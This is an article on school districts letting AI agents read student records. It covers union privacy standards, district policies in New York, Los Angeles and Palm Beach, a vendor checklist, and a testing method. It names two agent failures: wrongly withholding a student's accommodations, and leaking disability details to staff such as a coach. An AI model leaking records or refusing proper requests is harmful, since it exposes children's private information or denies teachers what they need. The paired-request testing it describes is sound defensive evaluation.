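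The unions defend the standard mainly as better than the alternatives. AFT quotes its president, Randi Weingarten, as saying that "anything less than legally enforceable provisions is simply a wish list". She still wants the terms in law, according to *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (Modan, 2026). The UFT's president, Michael Mulgrew, supports both the standard and New York City's restrictions on student use. These positions are consistent because a contract limits what a company does with data, while a school system decides whether children should use the product at all.

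### New York, Los Angeles and Palm Beach County

New York City Public Schools' rules for 2026–27 mostly limit what students use. The district doesn't permit software with student-facing generative AI from preschool through eighth grade. High-school students must complete two 45-minute lessons on AI, and may use it in career programs or in one of five approved pilots. The restrictions don't apply to assistive technology that a student's IEP or 504 plan provides, so a school can't cite them to take away a child's speech software.

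Staff may continue to use AI for lesson planning and operational tasks, but not for grading, monitoring behavior, or making decisions about students, such as placement and promotion. Qualified professionals must develop all special-education documents, though it isn't clear whether they may start from an AI draft. Every tool must pass the city's privacy and security review, which the city acknowledges doesn't cover bias or whether a product improves teaching.

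None of this bars an approved agent from reading records for staff. A middle school counselor could ask one about any student she is responsible for, even though the students can't use a chatbot in class. The moratorium therefore does little to prevent an agent from leaking or withholding a student's information.

Los Angeles restricts student access to AI tools in every grade. Before September, students aged 13 or older could use approved tools after completing lessons in digital citizenship, according to K-12 Dive. LAist reports that a school board committee on generative AI will meet through April 2027. Like New York's moratorium, the restriction applies to students and doesn't determine which records an agent may open for an employee.

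Klein (2026) explains in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that even a ban on student use is hard to carry out when vendors build AI into products that schools already have. Los Angeles turned off the AI summaries in Google's search results on school devices. Keierleber reports that Google has said districts that opt out of its AI features will lose access to its search engine, and 39 Democrats in Washington have asked federal regulators to investigate. If the largest districts are clashing with Google over its AI features, a small district should settle its right to refuse such features before it signs a contract.

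Palm Beach County, a large Florida district, bars staff from entering confidential or identifiable information into unauthorized AI tools, including any without an approved data privacy agreement, according to Pineapple Report's *Palm Beach County schools adopt limits for artificial intelligence use*. Model policies from the California Department of Education and OSSE, the education agency for Washington, D.C., take a similar approach. Palm Beach also doesn't treat AI-generated records as official, because they may contain errors. That could discourage staff from relying on a false summary, but it probably doesn't exempt the summary from FERPA, since the U.S. Department of Education looks at whether a school keeps a record rather than what the school calls it.

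### A checklist

The table shows what a district should require before an agent reads real records, and whether the national agreement and the AFT standard already provide it. "Missing" means the district has to add the term or do the work itself.

| Requirement | Failure it prevents | National agreement | AFT standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions: each request runs under the staff member's own login and reaches only the students that person is responsible for | A clerk reads a counselor's notes through a district-wide token | Missing | Partial: scoped permissions for features that take actions |
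| Expiry: the district revokes the connector's key when a trial or contract ends | A thief uses a forgotten key, as happened at Illuminate | Missing | Partial: the vendor's departing employees lose access within 24 hours |
| Fields: the connector returns accommodations without diagnoses, and other sensitive fields only when a task needs them | A general question sends a student's whole profile to the model provider, as a former AllHere employee alleged | Partial: lists data types for each product, not for each user or task | Partial: only data strictly necessary for the product |
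| Actions: the agent starts as read-only, a person approves outside messages and changes to records, and the agent can't edit an IEP | Eleven families learn who failed a quiz, or a plan changes without the parents' knowledge | Missing | Partial: human oversight, perhaps only for students' agents |
| Logs: the district can see who asked, what the agent opened and what it changed, for at least two years | Nobody can trace who cleared a 504 flag | Missing | Partial: 180 days |
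| Subprocessors: the vendor names every company that receives student data and gives notice before adding one | Records go to a model provider the district has never heard of | Partial: equal protection, but no list or notice | Included, with a right to object |
| Deletion: covers transcripts, memory, test files and backups, and can pause for one child | Old records remain for an intruder to steal, or vanish after a parent asks to see them | Partial: 60 days, with no separate rule for backups | Partial: 180 days, with backups and legal holds |
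| New features: stay off until the district approves them | An update adds an agent to a product the district already uses | Missing: silence counts as acceptance | Partial: notice and an off switch |
| Leakage test | The agent tells a coach about a disability | Missing | Missing |
| Overblocking test | A substitute never learns that a student gets extra time | Missing | Missing |

Permissions and fields should come first, because they limit what the agent can retrieve, while a contract mostly helps after something goes wrong. The tests need the most new work. The academy's list of 25 steps before deployment includes testing data export and the administrative tools, but not testing whether the product gives the right information to the right person.

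A district can run both tests on a copy of its student information system that contains only invented students. This lets the vendor study the failures, since the AFT standard forbids vendors to benchmark models on real student data. Testers can write pairs of requests that differ only in who is asking, as Siu and colleagues did. For example, Luis's chemistry teacher and basketball coach might both ask what he needs during a test. The agent should give Luis's accommodations to the teacher but not to the coach. The testers should count leaks, open refusals and silent omissions separately, and check the tool log for information that the agent retrieved or sent elsewhere but left out of its answer.

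The pairs should include cases likely to cause trouble, such as a substitute who arrived that morning, a 504 plan that exists only as a PDF, two students with the same surname, and a divorced father who still has the right to see his daughter's records.

If each request carries the same risk, 60 improper requests would have about a 95% chance of exposing an agent that leaks one time in 20, but only about a 45% chance of exposing one that leaks one time in 100. The same arithmetic applies to wrongful refusals of proper requests. A clean result is therefore good evidence against frequent faults but not rare ones, so the district still needs to review the agent's logs and ask teachers what information it wrongly withheld.

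The district should repeat the tests whenever the vendor changes the model, the connector or the agent's instructions. That is a lot of work for a district with two technology staff. The consortium's state alliances could share test cases and results the way districts now share contracts. Each district would still have to run a short version of the tests, because another district's results won't show that its own rosters are out of date or that half its 504 plans are missing from the database.
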